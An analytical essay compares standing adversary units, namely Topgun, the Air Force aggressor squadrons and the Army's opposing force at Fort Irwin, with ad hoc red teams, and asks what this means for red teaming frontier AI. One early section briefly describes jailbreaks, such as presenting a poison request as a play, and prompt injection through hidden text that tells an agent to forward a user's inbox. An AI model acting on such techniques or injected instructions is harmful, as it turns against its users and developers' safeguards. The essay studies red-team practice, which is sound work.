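# Permanent adversary units as a model for red teaming frontier AI

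## What a permanent adversary unit is and what it is meant to do better

A red team is a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses in a plan, system or organisation. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the colour to 1812, when the Prussian army took up a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. Computer security borrowed the practice from the military, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security. According to the *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such a group is meant to show both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team.

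A permanent adversary unit is a red team with its own staff, budget and doctrine that attacks the same kind of target year after year, whereas an ad hoc red team forms for one test and then dissolves. Soldiers call a unit that plays the enemy in an exercise an opposing force, or OPFOR, and the US Army keeps one at its National Training Center in California. The US Navy has an older example, a standing programme that has looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might threaten its ballistic missile submarines. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, praised the programme as a success in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003).

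It is not obvious that making an adversary unit permanent improves its work. The question now matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable models use red teams to look for dangers in them.

### An invented exercise

A permanent adversary unit is a standing team that does nothing but attack its own organization's defenses, with its own budget and a manual that it rewrites as it learns. An ad hoc red team is hired for a single test. For example, a container port whose owner fears that thieves could collect a container with forged papers might hire five consultants for a fortnight to try it. A port with a permanent adversary unit would instead keep six people on the payroll whose only job is to try to steal its containers.

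Either port needs exercise control, the people who run the exercise, set its rules and decide what each side may do. Three managers from head office take this role and draw up rules of engagement, the written limits on what the red team may attack, when and how. Nobody may touch the cranes or threaten staff. Within those limits the first week is free play, which means that the attackers choose their own moves and can win. They phone a clerk, persuade her to give them a release code and send a lorry. The managers do not want a load of real televisions on the public road, so the lorry stops short of the gate. Exercise control then has to decide what effect the simulated attack had, which is called adjudication. In this case, it decides whether the guard would have waved the lorry through.

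When the chairman comes to watch in the second week, exercise control tells the red team to use the north gate at ten on Thursday. Guards are waiting there, and the chairman sees an arrest. This is scripting, which means fixing moves or outcomes, before or during play, so that the exercise reaches a chosen end. Scripting has legitimate uses, such as letting guards rehearse an arrest. It becomes misleading if Thursday's arrest is presented in the annual report as evidence that the port can stop thieves.

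### How people red team AI models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers use safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with harm. These include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a play. A universal jailbreak works across a class of requests, so an attacker does not need a new jailbreak for each one.

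Prompt injection is an attack on a model's user. Many models now work as agents that read web pages and email and then act on them. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, such as a command in invisible text to forward the user's inbox.

A test usually runs in rounds. The testers get access to the model, pick a harm, and write inputs meant to produce it, changing the wording, language or fictional scenario until an input works or time runs out. Inie and colleagues, in an interview study summarised by Majumdar and colleagues, sorted these methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. A person or another model then judges whether the output is harmful, which is a form of adjudication. The developer retrains the model or tightens a filter, and ideally the testers attack again.

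AI companies' own staff do much of the red teaming of frontier models. Companies also hire outside testers, often briefly before a release. Governments run their own tests, in Britain through the AI Security Institute. The public takes part through competitions and bug bounties, which are cash rewards for reporting flaws. In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise.

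### Why a standing unit might do better

The plainest reason to make a unit permanent is memory, because when a team dissolves, its members take with them their knowledge of what nearly worked. Sandoz, who headed the red team in a US military experiment on hunting mobile missile launchers, concluded in *Red Teaming* (2001) that the work needs continuity as well as expertise, and that military commands and agencies find it hard to spare good people. Memory may matter more in AI than in ordinary software because the flaws last longer. A small code change often fixes a software bug, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They also describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with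 the same weakness.

People who attack together repeatedly should also get better at it. In Sandoz's experiment, the red operators learned over a series of trials to fire missiles in salvos, use deception and stage more operations from towns, and the defenders' sensors performed worse as a result. The experiment covered only one team in one simulation, so it does not show whether the skill would last for years.

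A permanent unit also has more time to learn the system it is attacking. Consultants hired for a fortnight spend much of it learning their way around. The Defense Science Board thought access to the details of the submarine programme was vital to the Navy team's work. In its account of missile defence, red teams had little contact with the system's designers, and their descriptions of countermeasures tended to have little effect on the programme. Probing the system's own weak points required a continuous and detailed exchange with the designers, which the Board found "difficult to achieve and sustain".

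The last reason is that a standing unit can secure stable funding and senior support before it finds anything embarrassing. A red team has to bring unwelcome news to people who can act on it, so it needs what the Board calls "top cover", meaning support from high in the organisation. The Navy team had stable funding and answered directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's chain of management and could order corrections.

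Permanence can also compromise a team's independence. The Board lists capture by the bureaucracy among the typical causes of failure, and adds that a red team can capture itself by guessing what its sponsor wants to hear. A six-person team that needs its budget renewed every year and eats lunch with the guards has reasons to go easy, as do consultants who hope for another contract. The Board expected most red team members to serve temporarily, and believed that an organisation's culture would do more for red teaming than attempts to institutionalise it. Sandoz proposed a compromise, a small standing team that ad hoc teams reinforce for particular events. These are the judgements of experienced people, and neither Sandoz nor the Board compared a standing team with an ad hoc team on the same target.

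### Three meanings of "outperform"

A permanent adversary unit could be better than consultants in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other two. It might find more flaws, say eleven ways out of a port's gate where the consultants find four. It might improve the defender, so that after two years the port's guards catch more forged papers. Or it might change a decision, so that the port's owner buys a new release system he would otherwise have put off.

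American missile defence shows that a red team can find flaws without clearly changing decisions. In the 1990s the programme's managers set up the Countermeasures Hands-On Program. For each mission it gathered about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers, gave them no classified information about the defences, and asked them to devise ways of defeating them. Often they also built the devices, using commercial software and standard machine tools, and several worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen missions, the Defense Science Board still could not tell whether the programme had had much impact on missile defence. The example also complicates the case for permanent units, because although the programme lasted about a decade, it deliberately brought in new people for every mission, since the worry was about what an unsophisticated enemy could do.

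Making the defender better is another, separate achievement. During Sandoz's trials, the blue side invented new tactics and countermeasures in response to red's actions. That is improvement of a kind, but it took place in a simulation, and it leaves open whether anyone bought different equipment afterwards. The Air Force's red team, by contrast, told the Board that it measured success by whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase.

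Interpreting the results of AI red teaming requires the same care, because testers can find many jailbreaks without the developer improving its safeguards, and the developer can improve its safeguards without delaying a release. If the developer does delay a release, the board's worries may have contributed more than the testers' skill.

### Four places where an adverse finding can disappear

An adverse finding is a test result that reflects badly on the system tested or on its owner. Whoever controls a test can prevent or hide such a finding by limiting the permitted moves, influencing the adjudication, scripting the ending or editing the report. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), written for the US Naval War College, catalogues failures in professional military games and includes a counterpart to each of these.

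If exercise control at the port had forbidden telephone calls to clerks, there would have been no stolen code to report. Weuve and colleagues call a scenario "artificially constrained" when it leaves out realistic options without a reason based on the game's objectives. The reason matters because every test has limits. Sandoz lists those on his own team. It could not mount aggressive air defence operations, because they would have interfered with studying how the blue side managed its sensors. It had to keep up a certain tempo of missile firing and could not launch from towns or forests. The computer simulation also capped the number of ordinary vehicles among which launchers could hide. Some of these limits look sensible and some merely practical, but several made the launchers easier to find, and readers can allow for that only because Sandoz recorded the limits.

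Adjudication is harder for outsiders to observe. In May 1942 the Japanese fleet rehearsed its Midway operation in a four-day war game. The Defense Science Board recounts that the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. Bad adjudication can also be accidental. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, recalls a computer model that gave American tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. The figure dated from before infrared imaging and night vision goggles, and it stayed in the program until commanders in a student game kept complaining about their results. Rubel suggests, probably rightly, that umpires record the main assumptions behind each ruling so that analysts can trace an outcome back to them.

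When a game's ending is scripted, the attackers' skill does not matter. Weuve and colleagues describe games built around a pre-ordained outcome, in which "playing to win" breaks the game. The best-known accusation of scripting concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise whose opposing commander objected to the constraints on his play. Deadlines cause a milder version of the problem. Rubel notes that military games have to finish on a fixed day, so directors skip ahead to the next phase and assume the decisions players would have made in between, which means the umpires partly determine the course of the game.

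A finding that survives a game can still be rejected or misreported afterward. Weuve and colleagues list as problems both the "rejection of inconvenient analytical conclusions" and the habit of announcing that a game has validated a concept. Problems can also go unaddressed because participants stay silent. At the Midway game, somebody asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague answer. Many officers left dissatisfied with the plan but did not voice their reservations, and American carriers later appeared on that flank. Rubel thought sponsors' wish to control results was "probably not curable" as long as large purchases and careers depended on them. He wanted the Defense Department, or failing that Congress, to appoint a kind of inspector general to observe major war games and report on them.

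### Has AI red teaming become too narrow?

All this assumes that the red team is attacking the right thing, and Majumdar and colleagues argue that in AI it often is not. They say red teaming began as a way of thinking critically about a whole undertaking, including whether to go ahead with it at all, but that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in models that companies have already built. NIST's definition of a *red team exercise* is wider, covering attempts to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes.

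Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to keep testing the model, but as the smaller part of their job. The larger part would be examining the system across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During maintenance, it might ask whether staff receive so many false alarms that they would miss a real one, which jailbreak attempts can't reveal. A further layer of red teaming would examine risks that arise when agents, people and institutions interact. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that AI evaluations miss what happens once people use a system when they test only its immediate output. They propose using red teams to identify failures and field tests to measure how common those failures are in regular use.

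The diagnosis is persuasive, but it comes from a position paper and isn't backed by a measured comparison of broad and narrow red teaming. Narrow red teaming is also easier to measure. A team that hunts jailbreaks can repeat last year's attacks and count how many still work, but there is no obvious way to score a team for questioning a project's assumptions.

Sinha and colleagues also think that AI red teams concentrate too much on the model. They propose making AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming, with the same rules, disclosure habits and tools. They reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the two sides agree scope and rules, or a scan of the surrounding system for weak points, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice,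 since a company team may well agree its scope in a meeting and never write about it. Still, the two literatures barely overlap, while real attackers will exploit a weak point in either the model or the software around it.

That indifference is also their answer to the opposing view that AI differs in kind from software, and that modelling red teaming on cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. Majumdar and colleagues take a position between the two. They recommend learning from cybersecurity but concede that its methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and they dislike treating red teaming as a purely adversarial contest.

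The cyber rulebook would make adverse findings much harder to suppress, because Sinha and colleagues want the host organisation to give good-faith testers legal protection and let them publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. But they also make the host responsible for defining the scope of the test, and the red team responsible for putting the host's goals first. A developer that did not want to hear about a weakness could therefore rule it out of scope before testing began.

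## Adversary squadrons in American air combat training

The US Navy's Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, is a standing unit whose instructors play enemy pilots in practice dogfights against the Navy's own crews. It opened in 1969, during a pause in the air war over North Vietnam, and when the fighting resumed in 1972, Navy crews did far better than before. The Air Force fought the same enemy but had no such unit until the war was nearly over. Comparing the two services is therefore a rare, though flawed, test of whether a permanent adversary improves the people who train against it.

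### The review that led to Topgun

The Navy's worry began with its missiles. Its newest fighter, the F-4 Phantom, had no gun and relied on the radar-guided Sparrow and the heat-seeking Sidewinder. Operational tests had suggested that 71 per cent of Sparrows and 65 per cent of Sidewinders would hit. In combat up to 1968, fewer than 9 per cent of Sparrows and about 15 per cent of early Sidewinders brought down an aircraft. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, blames the tests. The testers fired almost entirely at high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre, many of which had artificially strong radar echoes. They dismissed the failures that still occurred as the result of poor maintenance or badly run tests.

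In July 1968 the head of the Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why air-to-air missiles were performing so poorly in combat. Naval Air Systems Command published his findings in 1969 as the *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review*, usually called the Ault report. Navy and Air Force pilots had by then fired almost 600 missiles in combat, with about one kill for every ten attempts. Goodspeed (2016), in *A Look Back at Top Gun*, puts the number of engagements at 360.

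Ault's ad hoc team worked from August to November in five groups, visited factories, depots and carriers, and held a symposium at which more than 200 people identified slightly over 200 problems. Watts (2008), in a study for the think tank CSBA, counts 242 recommendations in the team's report. Most of the report covered missiles and their upkeep, but a few pages covered aircrews. In exercises on an instrumented range, which records where each aircraft is, experienced pilots had taken about half of their simulated shots from positions outside the missile's limits.

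Ault's temporary team traced part of the trouble to 1960, when the Navy disbanded a standing unit, the Fleet Air Gunnery Unit, and "a gradual loss of expertise and continuity" set in. Ault recommended a new school at Miramar, near San Diego, which the Navy would evaluate after a trial period. Goodspeed dates the school's founding to 3 March 1969, when it worked out of a trailer, while Watts and Angevine put it in late 1968. The first class graduated in April 1969.

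### How instructors played the enemy

The early course consisted of 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air. Instructors flew aircraft that resembled North Vietnamese fighters in size and performance, a method called dissimilar training. The A-4, a small attack jet, stood in for the MiG-17, which was slower than the F-4 but more agile. MiG-17 pilots tried to lure F-4s into slow, turning fights, and crews that had practised only against other F-4s had never faced such an opponent. At Topgun they could make the mistake of turning with one, lose, and hear afterwards what they should have done. A good crew could use the F-4's greater speed and rate of climb to get behind the MiG. Instructors also told students to fire Sidewinder missiles and avoid the unreliable Sparrow.

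Graduates went back to their squadrons and taught the others. More than 200 naval aviators had taken the course by mid-1972.

The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001) later reported that such training depends on a skilled, independent opponent who uses the enemy's tactics and equipment. It also depends on frank feedback, trainees who expect to fail, and an instrumented range that lets everyone reconstruct the fight. Topgun managed without such a range at first, because the Navy did not get one until the autumn of 1972.

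Air Force pilots got little practice in air combat. Before the war, they flew more than 100 ground-attack missions in a standard six-month training period but only six against other aircraft. Commanders worried about accidents, so they restricted hard manoeuvring and had pilots practise only against aircraft like their own. Some officers proposed changes during the war, but the Air Force needed new pilots too urgently to adopt them.

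### The exchange ratios

An exchange ratio, or kill ratio, is the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost in air combat. The Navy's ratio is usually given as 2.4 to 1 before the bombing halt of 1968 and 12.5 to 1 after the fighting resumed. The Defense Science Board confirms the second figure and rounds the first to 2 to 1. It puts the Air Force at 2 to 1 in both periods. Its ratios are based on the 110 aircraft that the two services together shot down in 1965–68 and the 74 they shot down in 1970–73.

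The counts for each service are smaller. The counts behind the 2.4 figure come from *A Memorable Day* on The Aviation Geek Club, an enthusiasts' website. The Air Force's total before 1972 was calculated by subtraction from the wartime totals in Sayers (2018, HistoryNet).

| Service and period | Shot down | Lost | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 1965–68 | 34 | 14 | 2.4 to 1 | The Aviation Geek Club |
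| Navy, Oct 1967–Oct 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 | Watts |
| Navy F-4s only, same months | 3 | 6 | 0.5 to 1 | Watts |
| Navy F-4s, Jan 1972–Jan 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 | Watts |
| Air Force, before 1972 | about 89 | about 40 | 2.2 to 1 | Sayers, less Angevine's 1972–73 figures |
| Air Force, Oct 1967–Mar 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 | Angevine |
| Air Force, Jan 1972–Jan 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 | Angevine |

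The 24 Navy kills exclude one by a Marine crew flying from a Navy carrier, which probably explains the difference between the kill ratios of 12 and 12.5. In fights where one side lost an aircraft, the Navy went from winning 34 of 48 to winning 24 of 26. The Air Force won about two in three throughout.

The apparent improvement depends on the baseline. Watts compares the F-4 crews of 1972 with F-4 crews in the last 13 months before the halt, and finds a twenty-four-fold improvement. The improvement is about fivefold when measured against the Navy's whole record from 1965 to 1968. This longer baseline is fairer, because the Navy ordered Ault's review after an unusually bad run, and some recovery was likely whatever the Navy did.

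Even the fivefold figure depends on a count of only two losses in the later period. Sayers counts three, which would lower the later ratio to about 8 to 1. The Navy won 34 of 48 fights in the earlier period and 24 of 26 in the later one. If nothing had changed, there would be roughly a 4 per cent chance of a gap at least that wide, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. But the test assumes that every fight was independent, and the Navy won eight of them on a single day, 10 May 1972.

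### Other explanations for the Navy's success

Watts calls the comparison between the services "as close to a controlled experiment as can be found" in combat, and gives Topgun most of the credit for the gap. The Defense Science Board agrees, but Sayers, who spent 28 years as a military analyst, thinks geography and radar explain most of it.

His best argument is about radar coverage. In 81 per cent of American aircraft lost in air combat, the crew did not know they were under attack or found out too late. Navy pilots flew mostly near the coast, where ships could warn them of approaching MiGs. Air Force formations flew overland from Thailand with patchy radar cover, and from August 1967 MiG-21s used ground radar to get behind them undetected and make a single supersonic pass.

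In August 1972 the Air Force brought in Teaball, a control centre that combined radar with intercepted enemy radio traffic and warned pilots in real time. From then on the Air Force shot down 26 aircraft and lost six, at least three of them while Teaball's communications were down. Subtracting these from Angevine's totals gives 22 kills and 18 losses for the earlier months of the campaign, so Air Force results improved sharply without a school like Topgun.

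Radar explains less of the Navy's improvement, because the Navy had fitted its warning ships with a better radar in early 1967, before its worst period. The Navy later trained its radar controllers thoroughly in directing dogfights, and they worked closely with Topgun graduates, so it is hard to separate the controllers' contribution from the pilots'.

The Navy also had a better missile. In 1972 its new Sidewinder brought down 23 aircraft in 50 firings, while the Air Force's latest version brought down four in 31. The Air Force asked for the Navy's missile but could not fit it to its own launchers. Topgun still accounts for some of this advantage, because its instructors steered crews towards the Sidewinder, and Navy crews used it for 23 of their 24 kills. Air Force crews preferred the Sparrow and used it for 30 of their 48 kills, although two-thirds of the Sparrows that the two services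 fired malfunctioned.

The two services also faced different opponents and flew different missions. Seven of the eight aircraft the Navy shot down on 10 May were MiG-17s, which North Vietnam then largely withdrew from combat. The Air Force's losses included unarmed reconnaissance planes and a rescue helicopter. Counting only fighters on patrol against MiGs, Sayers puts the Navy's kill ratio after Topgun at 8.7 to 1 and the Air Force's for the last five months of the war at 15 to 1, from 15 kills and one loss. The Air Force had done about as well between January and July 1967, with 29 kills and two losses on air-to-air missions, but it fared badly once the MiG pilots changed tactics. A high ratio over a few months may therefore owe as much to the enemy's choices as to training.

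The Air Force was also not a clean comparison group. It would not send pilots on a second tour until everyone had served one, so it kept replacing experienced crews with new ones. Its fighter pilots averaged more than 500 hours in their type of aircraft in 1965, but those facing MiGs in June 1968 averaged 240. *USAF Fighter Weapons School*, a pilots' forum post and therefore a weak source, describes a rushed Air Force course in 1972 that used T-38 trainers as enemy aircraft. If that is right, some Air Force crews had a little of the same training before the war ended.

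In interviews after the war, Air Force F-4 crews named the Navy's training programme as the first reason for its better record. Navy fliers said their fights with MiGs were "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". An essay from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that Topgun merely taught tactics that the Air Force's own weapons school had worked out a dozen years earlier. If so, the Air Force had already developed the tactics and still did worse, which suggests that its crews lacked practice against a convincing enemy.

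Topgun probably helped the Navy a good deal, as did a better missile and better controllers, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to Topgun. They also measure only how trainees fought afterwards, not how many weaknesses the instructors found. And because they compare a standing adversary with almost no adversary, they don't show whether a temporary team of equally good pilots would have done as well.

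### Aggressors and Red Flag

The Air Force formed its first aggressor squadron, the 64th, in October 1972 at Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas, after instructors there pushed for it. The pilots flew T-38s, which are close to the MiG-21 in size and performance, copied Soviet tactics and wore Soviet-style name badges, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Aggressors* (2017). A second squadron, the 65th, followed in 1975, and two more opened in Britain and the Philippines a year later.

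In the 1970s, the aggressors' cheap F-5s won early engagements against the Air Force's expensive new F-15, and some in Congress considered buying large numbers of F-5s instead. Air Force leaders replied that F-15 pilots had not yet learned to fight aircraft unlike their own. The F-15's later combat record supports this explanation, but at the time the defeats could be blamed on either the aircraft or the training.

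In November 1975 the Air Force began Red Flag, a two-week exercise in which visiting units fly large mock missions against the aggressors. Richard Suter, the Vietnam veteran who promoted the idea, had noticed that most aircrew losses since the First World War came in the first ten missions. Red Flag was meant to let pilots make their beginners' mistakes in training over Nevada rather than in combat. The Army followed in 1981 with a resident opposing force at its National Training Center.

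Suter's pattern may arise because weak pilots die early and leave the strong ones to fly the later missions, rather than because experience keeps pilots alive. H. K. Weiss, who studied air combat in the Second World War and Korea, believed the first explanation. In his data, a novice had less than an even chance of winning his first decisive fight, while a pilot with five kills had a 95 per cent chance of winning his next. The Defense Science Board thought Topgun had proved Weiss wrong by producing similar skill through training, but that conclusion depends on the reliability of the Vietnam figures.

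The Board had firmer evidence that such skill fades. At a Navy bombing school modelled on Topgun, 14 hours of flying cut the average pilot's bombing error by a factor of 3.3, but 45 days later accuracy was back where it had started. Pilots can recover lost skills quickly with refresher training, but someone has to be available to provide it. This need for repeated training is a better argument for a permanent adversary unit than the exchange ratios are.

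### How the Air Force closed and revived the 65th

Adversary squadrons are tempting to cut in peacetime. In 1989 the Air Force had four of them, with 24 aircraft each. The 65th stood down that year, as the Soviet threat receded and the squadron's F-5s wore out. By December 1999 the Air Force had eight to ten F-16s dedicated to the adversary role, all old and unreliable.

For Red Flag, the Air Force borrowed pilots and aircraft from ordinary squadrons to play the enemy. The Defense Science Board objected that this gave the borrowed pilots "negative training" because they spent their time imitating enemy tactics. Trainees were also once again fighting aircraft like their own.

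The Air Force revived the 65th in 2005 with F-15s, then closed it again on 26 September 2014 to save money after the federal budget cuts of 2013. *USAF's Aggressors* gives the year as 2015, but Key.Aero's *65th AGRS re-form with Aggressor-schemed F-35As* and the U.S. Air Force's *65th Aggressor Squadron reactivates at Nellis AFB with aggressor force of F-35s* both give 2014. The 64th continued alone at Nellis with F-16s. The 65th returned on 9 June 2022 with F-35 stealth fighters, because the Air Force wanted its crews to practise against aircraft like China's newest.

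Contractors took on part of the work in the meantime. In October 2019 the Air Force awarded seven companies a $6.4 billion contract to cover a shortage of adversary aircraft. Felker (2020) complained that the companies' older jets could not imitate the most advanced enemy fighters, and doubted that the 11 F-35s planned for the 65th would be enough. Contractors have since worked alongside the Air Force's own squadrons, in what The War Zone's *Inside The Air Force's Elite Aggressor Program* calls "a booming industry for contractors". The Air Force has also kept adding its own aggressors, including the converted 706th Fighter Squadron. Air Reserve Personnel Center's *From fighter to aggressor* lists the 706th as one of four aggressor squadrons with their own fighters, the same number as in 1989.

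## The Army's resident opposing force at the National Training Center

The US Army opened the National Training Center in 1981 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, and stationed a full-time opposing force there. Since 1994 the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, nicknamed Blackhorse, has filled that role against visiting brigades of up to about 5,000 soldiers. Like Topgun's instructors, its soldiers play the enemy against American units as their regular job, but the regiment is far larger and replaces its people much faster. That makes it a good case for studying how a permanent adversary unit keeps its skill.

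### How a visit works

About ten brigades visit the center each year, and each spends two weeks in simulated combat over more than 1,000 square miles of desert. *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition* (Cady, 2018) describes these exercises. Weapons on both sides fire harmless laser beams, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits. Trainers travel with the visitors and revive the "dead" after each phase of the battle. They then hold an after-action review to go over what the unit did and suggest improvements.

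The scenarios are largely free play because both sides can react to each other. Visitors get the rules for simulating battle from the Exercise Operating Procedures, which the National Training Center (2025) calls the "sole source" on the subject.

Lasers show who shot whom in most cases, but they imitate shells imperfectly. A beam arrives instantly, so a gunner need not aim ahead of a moving target, and dust, smoke or camouflage netting will stop it. The records are also incomplete, and from the centre's early days through the 2000s analysts could match only about 30 per cent of the shots and hits to each other.

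### How the regiment keeps its skill

Colonel John Rosenberger (1999), in *Reaching our Army's full combat potential in the 21st century*, tried to explain why the regiment he commanded won almost every battle. The regiment drew on the same pool of soldiers as other units. It lost about 40 per cent of its soldiers to turnover each year, so it had to keep training newcomers, roughly 1,000 a year. Its equipment, from the 1960s and 1970s, was the oldest in the active Army.

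Rosenberger begins with organisation. The regiment's tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers lived, trained and fought together all the time. Its opponents were usually made up of units from different divisions or bases that had rarely trained together.

Newcomers learned to fight from just three manuals: the Army's pamphlet on opposing-force doctrine, the regiment's standing procedures and a handbook for motorised rifle companies. Each company then practised a few battle drills. Platoons, for instance, rehearsed crossing open ground in turns, with one group covering the other as it moved to the next rise. After every exercise they reviewed the results, and anyone who fell short repeated the task until they met the standard.

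Nobody could fight or lead until they had passed written and oral examinations, studied the terrain on foot, served an apprenticeship and shown that they could do the job. Company commanders had to demonstrate their formations and drills, and to direct supporting fire. The chief of reconnaissance had to show that he could analyse the ground and the enemy before a battle. Rosenberger thought this testing, which he considered foreign to the rest of the Army, was the underlying cause of the difference in performance.

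The regiment treated planning as a drill too. According to Rosenberger, the staff fought through three or four courses of action on paper before writing one order for the whole force. The order told each unit what to do, when and where, but never how. Seven or eight hours later, Rosenberger writes, the leaders walked through the battle on a large model of the terrain, and then each unit rehearsed with all its vehicle commanders. It was not unusual for a corporal or junior sergeant to finish a battle in command of a company, because everyone down to that level knew the plan.

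These methods let the regiment fight well even though it lost two-fifths of its people each year. Departing soldiers took their experience with them, but the regiment trained their replacements with the same manuals, drills and examinations. A permanent unit can therefore preserve what it has learned despite turnover if it writes the knowledge down and tests its members on it.

Research on the visiting battalions is mixed on the value of keeping people in post. *The Relationship of Unit Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance* (O'Mara, 1989), an early analysis for the Army Research Institute, found that units whose leaders had served longer in their positions did better at the centre. *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (Peterson, 2008) found no strong or widespread relationship between stable battalion leadership and proficiency there.

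### How often the opposing force wins

There seems to be no reliable public record of the regiment's wins and losses. The nearest thing is a study by the research institute RAND from before the regiment took over, when two other battalions played the enemy. *Applying the National Training Center Experience* (Goldsmith and Hodges, 1987) examined 113 battles that 17 visiting task forces fought in 1985 and 1986. It used the "take-home packages", the written reports that the centre gives each unit to guide its later training.

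An attack generally counted as a success if the attackers reached their objective, crippled the defenders and kept a coherent force. If both sides ended up too weak to fight, the battle counted as a standoff. The researchers also judged whether the attackers had scouted the defences well. They could not tell in 17 battles, which leaves 96 that they could judge.

| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Attacks | Succeeded | Failed | Standoff |
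|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing force | Good | 28 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing force | Poor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Visitors | Good | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Visitors | Poor | 50 | 4 | 38 | 8 |

The opposing force succeeded in 26 of 33 attacks and the visitors in 13 of 63. Goldsmith and Hodges warn against comparing the two sides directly, because their tasks differed. The opposing force made only deliberate attacks, for which it had time to prepare, while some of the visitors' attacks were hasty. But preparation time doesn't account for the gap, since the visitors succeeded in only 9 of their 45 deliberate attacks.

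Reconnaissance may account for much of the opposing force's advantage. The opposing force scouted well before 85 per cent of its attacks, compared with 21 per cent for the visitors. If the visitors had scouted well as often, and their success rates with good and poor reconnaissance had stayed the same, they would have won about 60 per cent of their attacks instead of 21 per cent. This estimate assumes that good scouting caused the victories, which the data cannot prove. The researchers judged both the scouting and the outcome from the same reports, so knowing who won may have influenced their view of who scouted well.

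China's army has a comparable unit, a professional "blue force" at the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia. In Chinese exercises red is the home side, so blue plays the enemy. Chinese military media reported that the blue force beat six of the seven brigades it fought in 2014. This is the army's own count, and readers cannot tell from the score alone what the rules were or what counted as a win. The score is weak evidence that the blue force was better than the brigades, because the conditions of the exercises may have favored it.

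### Is it skill or home advantage?

Rosenberger denies that the regiment wins simply because it trains more often or knows the ground. His own essay weakens his claim about training. He writes that nothing matters more to a unit's development than training often enough to maintain its standards, and he repeats this in his conclusion. Drills and examinations take time, and he says other units lacked the time and money to train as often.

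The regiment gets far more practice than the units it fights. Captain Jake Thomas, who runs its information warfare section, has spent seven years there and averages eight to ten battles a year, or 56 to 70 in total, according to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026). In the late 1990s, a visiting unit came to one of the Army's American training centres about once every 18 months. Breaking Defense calls constant practice the biggest secret of the regiment's success, but says it would be impractical to give every brigade as much.

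Knowing the ground clearly helps too. Goldsmith and Hodges thought visitors had little chance of matching the speed and accurate positioning of the opposing force's scouts, because "local knowledge is the key". But all five attacks that the opposing force made after poor reconnaissance failed, even though it knew the desert just as well. Before another attack the researchers describe, the defenders destroyed all eight of the opposing force's scout vehicles by one in the morning. Some defenders had also moved since the opposing force last observed them, and the attack largely failed. This limited evidence suggests that knowing the ground was not enough to win without current information about the defenders.

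The visitors are also predictable. When the Center for International Maritime Security republished Rosenberger's essay, one reader commented that the regiment knows how visitors usually attack and which small areas they have to reach. Another reader pointed out that the opposing force usually defends, which is consistent with the RAND data, where the visitors attacked in 77 of the 113 battles. The first reader added that the regiment's soldiers can go home to shower and sleep. That advantage is plausible, but the RAND study did not measure it.

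The regiment's old equipment is less of a handicap than it sounds, because many visiting units borrowed old vehicles from a pool at the centre, although Rosenberger describes opponents with the most modern weapons the Army could provide. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Military Readiness* (1999) that the pool's infantry fighting vehicles were 13 years old on average. Breakdowns kept about 15 per cent of tank and fighting vehicle crews out of training each day. Many crews also lost time learning to use older models than those they had at home.

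In the 2000s the Army reorganised its brigades into the kind of permanent combined team that Rosenberger wanted, which provides a rough test of his argument about organisation. According to one of the essay's readers, the regiment still beat these brigades regularly. Permanent teams may have helped, but they evidently did not remove the regiment's advantage.

Rosenberger explains convincingly how the regiment preserves its skill, but he does not show how much of its winning record comes from that skill. Results from fighting away from its home ground would be more informative. The first reader suggested sending the regiment to the Army's centre in Louisiana as a visiting unit.

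### What visiting units learn

GAO surveyed the commanders of all 123 active-duty battalions that trained in fiscal year 1998 at the Army's three centres, in California, Louisiana and Germany. Of the 96 who replied, 83 per cent said the exercises were very useful for improving their units' proficiency.

The benefit faded quickly, though. Some 42 per cent said that after three months the exercises were of marginal use or none. Units lost many of the people who had learned the lessons. Within 90 days, 57 per cent of battalions had lost their operations officer and 56 per cent their intelligence officer. One commander said that turnover had left his battalion mostly untrained within 30 days of its return. The visiting units needed a way to pass on what they learned as much as the regiment did, but they had less time to train newcomers.

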